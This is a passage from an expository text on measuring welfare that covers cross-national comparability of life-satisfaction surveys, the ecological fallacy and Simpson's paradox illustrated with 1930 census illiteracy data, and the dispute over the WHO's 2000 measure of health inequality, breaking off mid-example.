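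To test response consistency, Angelini and colleagues looked for respondents who resembled John. Among men of roughly his age, the correlation between how they rated their own lives and how they rated John's was only 0.09. It rose to 0.80 as the researchers also matched income, wealth, health, work and family, although few respondents were left. But a high correlation does not show that people apply the same standard to themselves and to others. The correlation could be perfect even if every Dane rated his own life one step higher than he would rate the same life in someone else.

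Angelini and colleagues also found that their correction brought the ranking closer to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.58 to 0.90. How much this supports the correction depends on how closely satisfaction should follow those three measures, and surveys of satisfaction are needed partly because we don't already know that.

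### Testing for measurement invariance

Another approach is to ask several questions about the same thing and check whether they work in the same way everywhere. The Satisfaction With Life Scale consists of five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", and people say how strongly they agree with each one. Statisticians assume that a person's answer to each statement has this form:

answer = intercept + loading × satisfaction + error

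The loading says how much the answer rises when satisfaction rises by one unit. The intercept sets the answer that a person at a given level of satisfaction will typically give. Researchers then test for measurement invariance in stages:

1. Configural invariance means that all five statements reflect a single underlying satisfaction in every group.
2. Metric invariance means that the loadings are also the same, so a unit of satisfaction changes the answers by the same amount in every group.
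3. Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are the same too, so equally satisfied people in different groups give the same answers on average.

Metric invariance is enough to compare how strongly satisfaction is related to, for example, income in two countries. Comparing the countries' averages requires scalar invariance for at least some of the statements. A fourth stage, strict invariance, also requires the errors to have the same spread in both countries.

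Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025), in *Life satisfaction around the world*, tested the scale on 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. They divided some nations by survey language, which gave them 72 national groups. The scale passed the first two stages reasonably well across these groups but failed the third, which requires equal intercepts. At that stage the measure of fit, on which about 0.95 is good, fell from 0.961 to 0.853, when the acceptable fall was about 0.01. Intercepts differed even between people who took the survey in different languages in the same country, such as English and French speakers in Canada, though there the scale came close to passing.

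The scale passed all three stages across gender identities and age groups, and men and women had almost identical average satisfaction. These results make it somewhat less likely that American men and women mean different things by "very happy", although the General Social Survey uses a different question.

To compare nations anyway, Swami and colleagues removed three groups that fitted badly and required equal intercepts for only two statements, "I am satisfied with my life" and "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". The comparison then depends on those two statements working the same way everywhere. This is somewhat doubtful, because in an earlier step of their analysis the intercept matched across only 47 of the 72 groups for the first statement and 38 for the second. They advise caution about the resulting ranking, in which French-speaking Canada, Israel, and Bosnia and Herzegovina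 came highest and the United Kingdom came near the bottom. The World Happiness Report ranks the United Kingdom 29th and Bosnia and Herzegovina 47th. The two rankings also differ because Swami and colleagues recruited most of their respondents online during the pandemic and did not try to make each sample nationally representative.

Passing the test would not have shown that nations use the scale alike either. Suppose that people in one country exaggerate their satisfaction by an amount c whenever they answer. Each of their answers then becomes

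intercept + loading × (satisfaction + c) + error

We would see the same result if everyone in the country really were more satisfied by c. The test can detect a habit that affects some statements more than their loadings would predict, but not a general tendency to describe one's life as better than it is.

People may also judge their lives by different standards. Swami and colleagues cite interviews about life satisfaction in which Germans talked about basic needs, such as somewhere to live, while Chinese participants talked about good living conditions, such as a high income. People with different standards could use the numbers in the same way and still give answers that are hard to compare.

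### Calibration questions

The economist Daniel Benjamin and his colleagues have developed a correction that works person by person. They ask calibration questions, which should have the same correct answer for everyone, and use the replies to estimate two features of how each person uses a scale. The shift is how far all of a person's answers lie above or below other people's. The stretch is how far apart the person spreads them:

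answer = shift + stretch × true level

For example, suppose a respondent rates how dark two patches of grey are on a scale from 0 to 10, and the correct answers are 3 and 8. She answers 4 and 7. Her ratings differ by 3 when the correct answers differ by 5, so her stretch is 3/5, or 0.6. Her shift is 4 − 0.6 × 3, or 2.2. If she rates her life at 5, the corrected figure is (5 − 2.2)/0.6, or about 4.7. If she rates it at 9, the corrected figure is about 11.3, which is off the scale. This can happen because a shift and stretch will not describe everyone's answers exactly, and because two ratings are too few to estimate the shift and stretch reliably.

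A patch of grey leaves less to interpret than a vignette, so people in different countries are more likely to be judging the same thing. But it is less certain that people use a scale the same way for shades of grey as for their own lives. Someone whose neighbours disapprove of boasting has no reason to be modest about a patch of grey, and may not be modest about vignette characters such as John and Carry either. If nations differ mainly in how people think they should talk about themselves, both methods could miss the difference.

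### Changing the question or the survey

A simpler check is whether a different question or survey produces the same ranking. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (Barrington-Leigh, 2025) compared the ladder with a common question about how satisfied people are with life as a whole. It used data from the Gallup World Poll, the World Values Survey and the Global Flourishing Study, a newer survey that covered 22 countries in its first round. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that the two rankings put the countries in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

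| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gallup ladder and Gallup satisfaction | 0.92 |
| Gallup ladder and Global Flourishing ladder | 0.80 |
| World Values satisfaction and Global Flourishing ladder | 0.75 |
| World Values satisfaction and Gallup satisfaction | 0.69 |
| World Values satisfaction and Gallup ladder | 0.66 |
| Global Flourishing ladder and Global Flourishing satisfaction | 0.59 |
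| World Values satisfaction and Global Flourishing satisfaction | 0.56 |
| Gallup satisfaction and Global Flourishing satisfaction | 0.23 |

Rankings from the same question often disagree across surveys, though they should agree if the two questions simply measured different things. The lowest correlation in the table is between two rankings by satisfaction, although it covers only 17 countries and the surveys are more than a decade apart. The two questions agree with each other in Gallup's data but not in the Global Flourishing Study, though they should agree in both if each survey had its own consistent effect on people's answers. The order of the questions does not obviously explain this either. Global Flourishing interviewers asked about satisfaction soon after the ladder and told people to keep the ladder in mind, while Gallup's interviewers left the satisfaction question until near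 the end.

Some differences are far larger than the 0.3 points in the earlier example. Bangladesh's average was 3.1 points higher on the World Values Survey's satisfaction question than on Gallup's ladder, and China's was 2.4 points higher. For Canada and the United States, the difference was at most 0.1. Even when both surveys asked about satisfaction, African countries averaged 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's.

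Egypt ranked near the top of the Global Flourishing Study by satisfaction and near the bottom by the ladder, although the same people answered both questions. The most common satisfaction score among Egyptians was 10 at every step of the ladder, and the most common step was 5 at every satisfaction score except 0. In Tanzania, people on step 0 most often gave 0 for satisfaction as well, but nearly half as many gave 10.

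Some respondents may be using only 0, 5 and 10, and Barrington-Leigh thinks that others may be answering almost at random. A single shift and stretch for each country could not correct such answers, and it would be hard to use them to compare even two Tanzanians. Random answers also pull the national average towards the middle of the scale, instead of cancelling out as random errors usually do, and the pull is stronger in countries where more people give them.

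### The case for comparability

The evidence in favour of comparing countries is also substantial. Gallup's ladder ranking agrees fairly well with the Global Flourishing Study's, and its national averages change little from year to year, so the ranking is unlikely to be mostly noise. But shared habits in how people answer could produce equally stable averages.

Similar circumstances also go with higher answers in many countries. Barrington-Leigh estimated how strongly 15 characteristics, including income, unemployment, marriage and exercise, predict both answers in each of the 22 countries. The two sets of estimates mostly agree, even for Egypt. The effect of unemployment is large and fairly consistent across countries. This is good evidence that people in these countries are responding to the quality of their lives, and that researchers can use the answers to learn what makes lives better.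 It is weaker evidence for the ranking, because Barrington-Leigh's model gives each country its own starting level, so a habit that raises everyone's answers in a country equally does not affect the estimates. If every Egyptian added two points to their answer, the estimated effect of losing a job in Egypt would not change.

We can learn more about a country's level of happiness from its national circumstances. According to Helliwell and colleagues, over three quarters of the variation in national averages across countries and years is explained by six variables: income per person, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption. Income and life expectancy would be unlikely to predict the answers so well if those answers mostly reflected national habits in answering surveys. But the World Happiness Report warns that these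 are correlations, and that some of the six variables come from the same surveys as the ladder. People who rate their lives favorably may also rate their government and friends favorably. The unexplained variation is also large enough that differences in these habits could matter. If national averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, a quarter of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of half a point.

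Immigrants offer another test, because they bring ways of talking about their lives from elsewhere. In the 2018 edition, countries ranked in essentially the same order by immigrants' answers as by those of people born there. Immigrants' countries of origin still had some influence on their answers, and in the twenty happiest countries they averaged about 0.2 points less than the native-born. The similar rankings suggest that where people live affects their answers more than where they learned to talk about their lives. Immigrants may instead soon adopt the local way of answering, but they would have to do so quite thoroughly to produce nearly the same ranking.

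The philosopher Michael Plant gives a reason to expect people to use scales alike. Someone who answers a survey normally wants the researchers to understand her. Nobody has told her exactly what a 7 means, so she looks for the interpretation that others are most likely to choose. Plant thinks the natural choice is to treat the ends of the scale as the real limits of how good or bad things can be, and the steps between them as equal. If most people reason like this, they will arrive at roughly the same scale without having agreed on one.

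Plant's argument is plausible for people who share a language and grew up with scales from 0 to 10. It is less convincing across countries, because the obvious choice depends on what people expect others to do, and people in Cairo and Copenhagen may expect different things. The Egyptian answers suggest that they sometimes do. The ladder adds another difficulty, because its top step is the best possible life "for you". A poor farmer who sees no prospect of a much better life might put himself near the top, above a richer person with more ambitious hopes.

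Differences in how people answer matter more when the gap between countries is small. Finland's average is 6.3 points above Afghanistan's. Even a difference as large as that between Bangladesh's two averages would account for only half of this gap, and nobody has proposed a habit of answering that could account for the rest. But a slight difference in how Finns and Icelanders talk about their lives would be enough to produce Finland's 0.22-point lead over Iceland.

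## Literacy and birthplace in the 1930 census: what group averages say about members

Even if Finns are better off on average than Icelanders, a particular Finn may not be better off than a particular Icelander, and whatever sets Finland apart may not make individuals better off. Researchers are often tempted to draw conclusions about individuals from group averages, because averages for places are easier to get than records of people. The best-known warning against this concerns illiteracy.

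In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 American census to examine whether immigrants and Black Americans were more likely than others to be illiterate. He calculated the correlations for 97 million people aged ten and over, then recalculated them from the percentages for the 48 states and for the Census Bureau's nine divisions of states. A negative correlation means that one thing tends to fall as the other rises, and at −1 it does so in a straight line.

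| | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth and illiteracy | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black and illiteracy | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

About 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. But states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, so someone who saw only the state figures might conclude that immigrants were more likely to be literate than natives. The state figures show the opposite pattern because most immigrants had settled in the North and West, where few natives were illiterate, and few had settled in the South, where many were. Illiterate immigrants raised illiteracy rates in northern states, but not to southern levels.

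For race, the correlation between groups has the same sign as the correlation between individuals but is much stronger. The share of Black residents in a census division closely predicted its illiteracy rate, but knowing a person's race helped little in predicting whether that person could read.

The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. The name comes from sociologists' use of "ecological" for statistics about areas. In a passage reprinted in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011), Hubert and Wainer say that Selvin named the fallacy in 1958 and that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had already described it in 1939.

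### Splitting the association

Take two invented states with 100 people each.

| | Immigrants | Illiterate immigrants | Natives | Illiterate natives | Illiteracy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30 | 6 | 70 | 2 | 8% |
| South | 10 | 3 | 90 | 9 | 12% |
| Both | 40 | 9 | 160 | 11 | 10% |

In both states, immigrants are more likely to be illiterate than native-born residents, at 20% versus 3% in the North and 30% versus 10% in the South. But the North has a higher percentage of immigrants and a lower illiteracy rate. With only two states, the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the illiteracy rate is exactly −1.

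If birthplace and illiteracy were unrelated, 2% of the 200 people (20% × 10%) would be illiterate immigrants. The actual share is 4.5%, an excess of 2.5 percentage points, which statisticians call the covariance. The same calculation gives an excess of 3.6 points within the North and 1.8 within the South, an average of 2.7. The overall excess is 0.2 points lower (10% × −2%) because the North is 10 points above the overall share of immigrants but 2 points below the overall illiteracy rate, and the South is the reverse.

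total excess = average excess within the states + part between the states

2.5 = 2.7 − 0.2

Welfare varies both within groups and between them, and an association between two characteristics likewise has a within-group part and a between-group part. The state percentages reflect only the between-group part, which is −0.2.

Robinson wrote this as a relation among correlations, which we can rearrange as

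r = η₁η₂rₑ + √(1 − η₁²) √(1 − η₂²) r_w

Here r is the correlation among individuals, rₑ is the correlation among state percentages, and r_w summarises the correlations within states. Each η measures how strongly a characteristic clusters by state, from 0 if every state has the same share to 1 if everyone in a state is alike. In the example, η is 0.25 for foreign birth and 0.07 for illiteracy. Even a state correlation of −1 contributes only about −0.02 to the individual correlation of 0.21, because most of the variation in both characteristics is within states.

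The state percentages would be the same if all eight illiterate northerners were natives. The members' literacy determines the state's rate, but many different populations share the same averages, so which members can read can't be inferred from the rate. This is compatible with the summary thesis.

The correlation also depends on how areas are grouped. When Robinson merged the states into divisions, the correlation between race and illiteracy rose from 0.773 to 0.946, although the data on individuals were the same. Merging areas tends to average out local variation, so the remaining points lie closer to a line.

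### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship holds within every group but reverses when we combine the groups. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, describes it as closely related to the ecological fallacy. Suppose the two states had these residents instead:

| | Immigrants | Illiterate | Natives | Illiterate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
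| South | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| Both | 100 | 14 (14%) | 100 | 21 (21%) |

Immigrants are more likely than native-born people to be illiterate in each state, but less likely overall, because most immigrants live in the more literate North. Within states, their illiteracy rate is 0.8 points higher on average. Differences between states contribute about −2.6 points, enough to reverse the sign of the total. In the earlier table, the between-state contribution was too small to do that.

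Individual records would prevent the ecological fallacy, since a researcher could see from them that immigrants were less literate, but Simpson's paradox can arise even with a perfect record of every individual. When it does, the right comparison depends on the question. Someone planning reading classes for all immigrants needs the overall figure of 14%. To find out whether immigrants read less well than natives in similar surroundings, a researcher should compare the two groups within each state.

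### Suicide in happy states

Readers can make the same mistaken inference from a finding about welfare. *Dark Contrasts* (Daly, Oswald and colleagues, 2011) compared life satisfaction with suicide rates in the 50 American states and the District of Columbia, using a survey of 1.3 million people. States with higher average satisfaction had somewhat higher suicide rates (correlation 0.249). Utah ranked first for satisfaction and had the ninth-highest suicide rate, while New York ranked 45th and had the lowest.

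Daly and colleagues then adjusted both measures for age, sex, race, education, income, marriage and employment. The correlation fell to 0.127, which they could not distinguish from zero. But a few unusual states, such as Alaska, influenced that figure, and the correlation between the states' rankings was 0.271.

Daly and colleagues believe that satisfied people are less likely to kill themselves, citing research that followed individuals over time. A state with more satisfied people can still have a higher suicide rate. Suppose that 95% of people are satisfied in one state and 90% in another, and that 10 in 100,000 satisfied people die by suicide each year in both. If the rate among dissatisfied people is 150 per 100,000 in the first state and 50 in the second, the overall rates are 17 and 14. The more satisfied state has the higher rate, although satisfied people are at much lower risk in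 both.

Daly and colleagues suggest that being unhappy may be harder to bear among happy people. But something else about the happier states might raise everyone's risk, and the state figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Adjusting for personal characteristics does not solve this, because the satisfaction survey and the death records cover different people, so nobody knows how satisfied the people who died had been. Daly and colleagues do not claim that happier individuals are at greater risk, and to that extent they avoid the ecological fallacy. But they do explain the pattern by claiming that dissatisfied individuals are at greater risk when their neighbours are satisfied, and testing that would require data on those individuals.

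Later work casts doubt on the pattern itself. In *Suicide in Happy Places*, Pendergast, Wadsworth and Kubrin (2019) studied 1,563 counties between 2005 and 2008, partly because people are more likely to compare themselves with others nearby than with everyone in their state. They found no significant relationship between average satisfaction and suicide, before or after adjusting for other county characteristics. Unlike Daly and colleagues, they controlled for region, which may explain much of the original pattern.

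Pendergast and colleagues also tested whether counties with more unequal satisfaction had more suicides, as the contrast explanation seems to predict. They found no such relationship overall. It appeared in only one of six age groups, people aged 45 to 54, which could easily be chance. Their test was weak because they added up the squared distances from each county's average instead of averaging them, so their measure of inequality also grows with the number of people interviewed. Like the state study, theirs had no record of how satisfied the people who died had been. Their study gives good reason to doubt that happier places have more suicides, but it doesn't show how happy neighbours affect an unhappy person.

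### What an average gap says about one member

We may learn little about a particular member from a comparison of averages, even a correct one. Suppose welfare is normally distributed in two groups with the same standard deviation, and the averages are d standard deviations apart. If we draw one member of each group at random, the difference in their welfare, in units of that standard deviation, has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add. The chance that the member of the group with the higher average is better off is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its average.

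| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | Chance that the member of the better-off group is better off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 92% |

The better-off group stochastically dominates the other in every row except the first, so stretching the scale cannot reverse the order of the averages. But when the gap is 0.2 standard deviations, a random member of the better-off group is worse off than a random member of the other group 44% of the time. If ladder answers in Finland and Iceland had a standard deviation of 2 steps, Finland's 0.22-step lead would be a gap of 0.11 standard deviations, and a random Finn would be ahead of a random Icelander about 53% of the time.

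A small gap between group averages can still matter for policy because it can make a proportionally large difference to the number of people who are badly off. Suppose we count people as badly off if they are more than two standard deviations below the better-off group's average. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, about 2.3% of the better-off group and 3.6% of the other group are badly off. If each group has a million members, the second has about 13,000 more badly off people. A health service would have good reason to plan for them, even though it could not identify them from group membership alone.

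### The reverse error

After Robinson, many researchers came to distrust group data altogether. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a common belief in epidemiology that associations among individuals are inherently more reliable than associations among groups. But it is also a mistake, known as the individualistic fallacy, to infer facts about groups from individuals alone while ignoring the places and institutions in which they live.

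Robinson published separate tables for New England, the Middle Atlantic, the East North Central states and the Pacific coast. In those four divisions combined, 4.1% of Black residents were illiterate, compared with 2.7% of white residents. In the other five divisions, which include the whole South, the figures were 19.2% and 2.9%, calculated by subtracting the four divisions from the national totals. The national correlation of 0.203 combines places where race made a small difference to literacy with places where it made a very large one.

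Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Response*, reanalysed the 1930 data using a multilevel model, which estimates the effects of personal characteristics and of states together. The model included each person's race and birthplace, and whether their state had Jim Crow laws segregating its schools. The states' racial and immigrant populations did not explain the large differences in illiteracy between them. Once the model allowed for these differences, a person's race and birthplace were much more weakly related to illiteracy. Illiteracy was higher in states with Jim Crow school laws, and the effect was strongest among Black people.

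States with segregated schools may also have been poorer or spent less on education, which makes it harder to say how much illiteracy the segregation laws caused. But the study gives good evidence that place mattered. Someone who treated Robinson's individual correlation as a fact about Black people, without asking which schools they had been allowed to attend, would have misunderstood its cause.

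Harvard Medical School reported an example of both errors from Glenn Firebaugh, a sociologist who wrote a commentary on the reanalysis. George Wallace, a segregationist, ran for president in 1968 and did better in areas with more Black residents. It would be an ecological fallacy to conclude that Black people voted for him. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) cites a survey in which only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had. But a survey that recorded only race and vote would miss that white people in North Carolina were more likely to vote for Wallace if they lived in areas with more Black residents.

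Welfare may depend on other people in a similar way. Suppose that each person's satisfaction depends only on how their income compares with the local average:

satisfaction = a + b × (own income − average income)

If b is positive, richer people are more satisfied than their poorer neighbours. But nobody becomes more satisfied if everyone's income rises by the same amount, and rich places are no happier on average than poor ones. Someone who studied only individuals in one place might wrongly conclude that making a whole country richer would make it happier.

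This does not support the remainder thesis. Average satisfaction in each place is the average of its members' satisfaction, and it was individual children who did not learn to read. Surroundings help explain how well the members' lives go, but they do not add a further good or harm that belongs to the group.

### What group data can establish

Group data do establish some facts about members, even without records of individuals. Suppose that 900 of a town's 1,000 residents belong to one ethnic group, and that 300 residents are poor. At most 300 members of the group are poor, which is 33%. At least 200 must be, because only 100 of the poor residents could be outsiders, so the rate is at least 22%. More generally, if a share x of residents belong to a group and a share y are poor, then the group's poverty rate lies between

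(x + y − 1)/x and y/x

with 0 as the lowest possible rate and 1 as the highest. This is the method of bounds, which the sociologists Duncan and Davis introduced in 1953. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) presents their example as an early case of partial identification, in which data narrow a quantity to a range without determining it.

Given the same figures, anywhere from none to all of the other 100 residents could be poor. The bounds are therefore often least useful for small minorities, unless the members live in areas where they are the majority.

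From the national totals that Robinson used, the illiteracy rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 29.6% among immigrants and from 0 to 4.7% among natives. The true rates were 9.9% and 3.1%, but because the ranges overlap, the totals do not show which group was less literate. Calculating bounds for each state or county and adding up the numbers of people can narrow the ranges. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) notes that such bounds require no assumptions about how the data arose but are usually rather wide. It narrows them by assuming that a group's rate changes linearly with its share of the local population.

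Researchers who want a single figure need stronger assumptions. The simplest method draws a line through the results for many areas and extends it to an imaginary area where everyone belongs to the group. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that such methods work if the group's members have the same average outcome wherever they live, whatever their share of the local population. White support for Wallace in North Carolina did not meet this condition, since it clearly depended on where the voters lived. If the researcher properly adjusts for other recorded characteristics, such as income and education, the average only needs to be the same among areas that are alike in those characteristics.

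To see how large the errors can be, Kuriwaki and McCartan used records of about 5 million registered voters in North Carolina, which include each person's race and party. 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. They then tried four methods of estimating the gap from precinct totals alone. All four exaggerated it, and one widely used method put it at 72 points. Part of the reason is that Black voters in heavily Black precincts had too much influence on the estimates for Black voters in general. A study that estimated a minority's poverty this way would tend to exaggerate it if members were poorer in the districts where they were concentrated than elsewhere.

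## The World Health Organization's dispute over measuring health inequality

Group averages can mislead badly, and one response is to stop sorting people into groups. Studies of health inequality usually compare groups, such as manual workers and professionals, and report the gap between their death rates. In 1999, researchers at the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, proposed measuring how much health varies across all the individuals in a country, without first grouping them by wealth, education or minority status (Murray, Gakidou and Frenk, *Health inequalities and social group differences*).

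Comparing social groups and comparing individuals can give opposite answers. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* recounts an earlier British case. The Black report found that inequality in mortality between social classes in England and Wales had grown steadily from 1955 to 1972. Le Grand and Rabin compared the lifespans of individuals, ignoring class, and found that inequality had fallen over the same period. Both findings can be true. Suppose half of manual workers die at 40 and half at 80, while half of professionals die at 42 and half at 82. A generation later, those ages are 65 and 75 for manual workers and 70 and 80 for professionals. The gap between the class averages has grown from 2 years to 5, but the shortest and longest lives are now 15 years apart instead of 42.

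### Why measure individuals?

Murray and his colleagues' first reason was that group averages hide variation among members. *Improving program targeting to combat early-life mortality by identifying high-risk births*, a later study of India in the 1990s, reports an average risk of death of 8% for infants in the poorest fifth of households. But 15% of births in the richer four fifths carried a higher risk, and a programme aimed only at the poorest fifth would miss them.

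Groupings are also hard to compare across countries. Manual workers in Sweden and Mali may have little in common, and occupations change as economies do. Murray's critics accepted this point but thought it was a reason to define social position more carefully.

The third reason concerned scientific method. A researcher who divides people by income has already guessed that income matters, and may never look for other causes. Murray and his colleagues thought that such a researcher also mixes the factual question of how unequal health is with the moral question of which inequalities are unjust. They wanted to measure the total inequality in health first and explain it afterwards. Economists do much the same when they measure income inequality across all households before asking how much of it class or race explains.

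### Risk and outcome

To measure how much health varies between people, researchers must first express each person's lifetime health as a single number. *Defining and measuring health inequality*, by Gakidou, Murray and Frenk, uses the healthy lifespan, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Someone who lives to 80 and spends the last 20 years in a state worth half of full health has a healthy lifespan of 70. A person's health expectancy is the average healthy lifespan of people with the same risks of illness and death at each age.

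Gakidou and colleagues then imagine a population in which everyone faces identical risks. Each person has a health expectancy of 56.5 years and a 93% chance of being in full health at age 20. Chance alone produces healthy lifespans ranging from 1 to 110 years. They conclude that a measure of health inequality should compare health expectancies and leave out differences due to luck. They cite Amartya Sen's view that equality should concern what people are able to achieve, whether or not they achieve it.

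They also imagine a second population, in which health expectancies run from 47 to 82 years but healthy lifespans are spread out almost exactly as they would be if everyone had the same expectancy. The total variance is again the sum of two parts, here the variance due to chance and the variance of expectancies. Because the first is much larger, even large differences in expectancy can have little effect on the total. In one of their simulated populations with equal risks, chance produces a variance of 568. If health expectancies also differed with a standard deviation of 7 years, they would add only 49, or about 8% of the new total.

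This is a good argument for studying risk if the aim is to find out whether a society gives people equal prospects. But someone who dies at age one has had far less life than someone who dies at 110, even if they began with the same chances. Health expectancy measures how well people's lives can be expected to go, whereas we have defined welfare as how well their lives actually go.

Gakidou and colleagues excluded from their measure of health inequality only differences due to the chance that remains once a person's risks are fixed. They counted differences due to genes, because medicine may learn to treat them, and differences due to smoking, because few smokers choose the risk with full information.

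### Estimating a risk that nobody can observe

Each person dies only once, so we cannot tell from one life whether the risk of dying at 30 was 1% or 20%. Researchers have to estimate that risk from what happens to similar people, which requires deciding who counts as similar.

Gakidou and colleagues proposed grouping children by their mothers. Suppose, to simplify their method, that every mother has two children and that 10% of all children die. If every child faces the same risk, 10% × 10%, or 1%, of mothers will lose both. If the risk is 2% in half of families and 18% in the other half, the average is still 10%, but 1.64% of mothers will lose both. In general,

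share of mothers who lose both = (average risk)² + variance of risk between families

An excess of families with two deaths is therefore evidence that some families face higher risks than others. Censuses and household surveys in many countries record how many children each woman has had and how many survive, so researchers can often make this comparison.

The calculation assumes that siblings face the same risk of dying and that one child's death does not affect another's chances. An infection that spreads between siblings would also produce families with two deaths. Differences in risk within families have the reverse effect. If each mother has a boy with a 2% risk and a girl with an 18% risk, only 0.36% of mothers will lose both, fewer than if all children had equal chances. Someone who looked only at deaths per mother would miss this large inequality between boys and girls.

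For adults, Gakidou and colleagues suggested comparing small areas. An American study that divided the residents of each county by sex and race had found life expectancies up to 41.3 years apart. Gakidou and colleagues acknowledged that comparing groups of any kind understates the differences between individuals, but expected finer groups to understate them less.

Wolfson and Rowe, in *On measuring inequalities in health*, tested the idea with two imaginary countries. In country A, everyone has a 50% risk of dying within ten years. In country B, half the people have a 25% risk and half have a 75% risk. Wolfson and Rowe simulated the deaths of 50,000 people in each country, divided the people at random into groups of between 25 and 2,000, and compared how much death rates varied from group to group. They found no difference in this variation between the countries.

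We can see why without a simulation. A person drawn at random from country B has a 25% or a 75% risk with equal probability, so the chance that he dies is 50%, just as in country A. In both countries, the death rates of random groups of n people have a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5/n)

This is 10 percentage points for groups of 25 and about 1 point for groups of 2,000. Someone who sorted the people of country B by risk would get groups with death rates near 25% and 75%, but she would already need to know what is associated with high risk.

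The example shows that a grouping reveals unequal risks only if it gathers people whose risks are similar. Real neighbours and siblings are not random groups, so small areas and families may still reveal some inequality. Wolfson and Rowe add that a researcher who chooses groups with this in mind is measuring the effect of particular characteristics, which Murray and his colleagues had wanted to avoid. They also found a problem with grouping children by mother. If contaminated water causes both miscarriages and infant deaths, the women at greatest risk will have fewer live births, and some will not appear in the data.

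Wolfson and Rowe preferred to follow people over time by linking census records to death certificates. Researchers could then estimate how income and education affect each person's risk of dying, and how much that risk varies among people who are alike in both. But as Wolfson and Rowe point out, the remaining variation may reflect a characteristic the researchers left out.

### The ranking of 191 health systems

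WHO did not wait for the methods to mature. Musgrove, Creese and colleagues (2000), in *The World Health Report 2000*, ranked the health systems of its 191 member states by a score with five parts:

| What the score measured | Weight |
|---|---|
| Average health | 25% |
| Equality of health | 25% |
| How well the system met people's expectations, such as prompt attention and respect | 12.5% |
| How equally it did so | 12.5% |
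| Fairness in paying for health care | 25% |

The weights came from a survey of 1,006 people, half of whom worked for WHO. Equality of health had the same weight as average health, so the definition of inequality could greatly change a country's score.

The measure of equality ran from 0 to 1. A country would score 1 if everyone had the same health expectancy, even though people would still die at different ages. But for most countries WHO could use only child mortality data, so the score measured how equally children were likely to survive. WHO lacked the data to calculate even that for 133 countries, so it estimated their scores. It told its executive board that it was using child survival "for the time being".

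Child survival is a poor substitute for health over a whole life. Nearly all the countries with the highest scores were rich, because they had largely eliminated child deaths, and when very few children die, their risks of dying cannot differ much. Musgrove and colleagues had better data for six countries, from studies of small areas that included adults. Chile was very equal for children but about as unequal for adults as Mexico and the United States. Musgrove and colleagues expected the rankings to change once they had data on adults elsewhere.

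### What the critics said

Braveman, Krieger and Lynch (2000) published the earliest reply in WHO's journal, the *Bulletin*, in *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health*. They pointed out that Murray and his colleagues were willing to compare geographical areas, which are also categories. Someone chooses an area's boundaries because health probably differs across them, and the differences often reflect wealth. They wrote that arranging individuals by their health alone "delays categorization but does not avoid it", because anyone explaining the inequality must eventually ask what the sick have in common.

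Braveman and colleagues also denied that comparing groups prejudges causes. If people with less schooling die younger, it does not follow that schooling prolongs life, but researchers have a place to start looking for causes. They can also study variation among people with little schooling, so the average need not hide it. Braveman and colleagues seem right about this, because averages mislead when researchers stop at them, and comparing groups does not require researchers to do so.

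Braveman and colleagues worried more about disadvantage. Murray and his colleagues had objected that comparing social groups means caring more about illness in a poor person than in a rich one. Braveman and colleagues agreed that a doctor should care equally about both, but argued that a government deciding how to spend public money should consider that poor people bear more illness and have fewer means of dealing with it. Politicians can also easily overlook people with little power if nobody publishes figures about them. WHO had started a programme in 1995 to help countries compare the health of rich and poor, and Braveman and colleagues feared that the new measure would replace it.

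In *World Health Report 2000*, a critique named after the WHO report it examined, Braveman, Starfield and Geiger (2001) checked whether WHO's new measure of health inequality could serve the same purpose as older ones. They compared WHO's scores for 44 countries with two common measures of the gap in child mortality between rich and poor. The correlations were modest and negative, so countries that WHO ranked as more unequal tended, if anything, to have smaller gaps between rich and poor. WHO's scores correlated more strongly with average child mortality. The critics said that a health minister whose country scored badly would not know where to begin reducing inequality.

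Murray's reply, published alongside, offered another explanation of the low correlation. A child's risk of death depends on water supply, immunisation, infant feeding and birth spacing as well as wealth. Gakidou and King had estimated this risk for each child in 50 countries from wealth, education and whether the family lived in a town, allowing for differences between families that these factors did not explain. In the Central African Republic, the typical risk was lower in richer households, but risks varied widely within every fifth of the wealth distribution. Murray wrote that it is no comfort to a child in a district with poor immunisation and a high rate of HIV to learn that her risk is unrelated to income, class or race.

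The 44-country comparison shows that WHO's measure could not replace figures on the gap between rich and poor. It does not show that the measure failed at its own task, because it was not designed to measure that gap. In his reply, Murray also concedes part of the critics' case, since his colleagues' estimates depended on sorting children by wealth, education and place. The individual approach avoided reporting results by only one of these categories, which is an advantage, but a smaller one than doing without categories.

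Asada and Hedemann (2002), in *A Problem with the Individual Approach in the WHO Health Inequality Measurement*, constructed a case in which the measure gives the wrong result. We can illustrate it with numbers. In country A, the state discriminates against one of two equally large groups. Everyone in that group has a health expectancy of 58 years, and everyone in the other group has 62. In country B, half of each group has a health expectancy of 55 years and half has 65.

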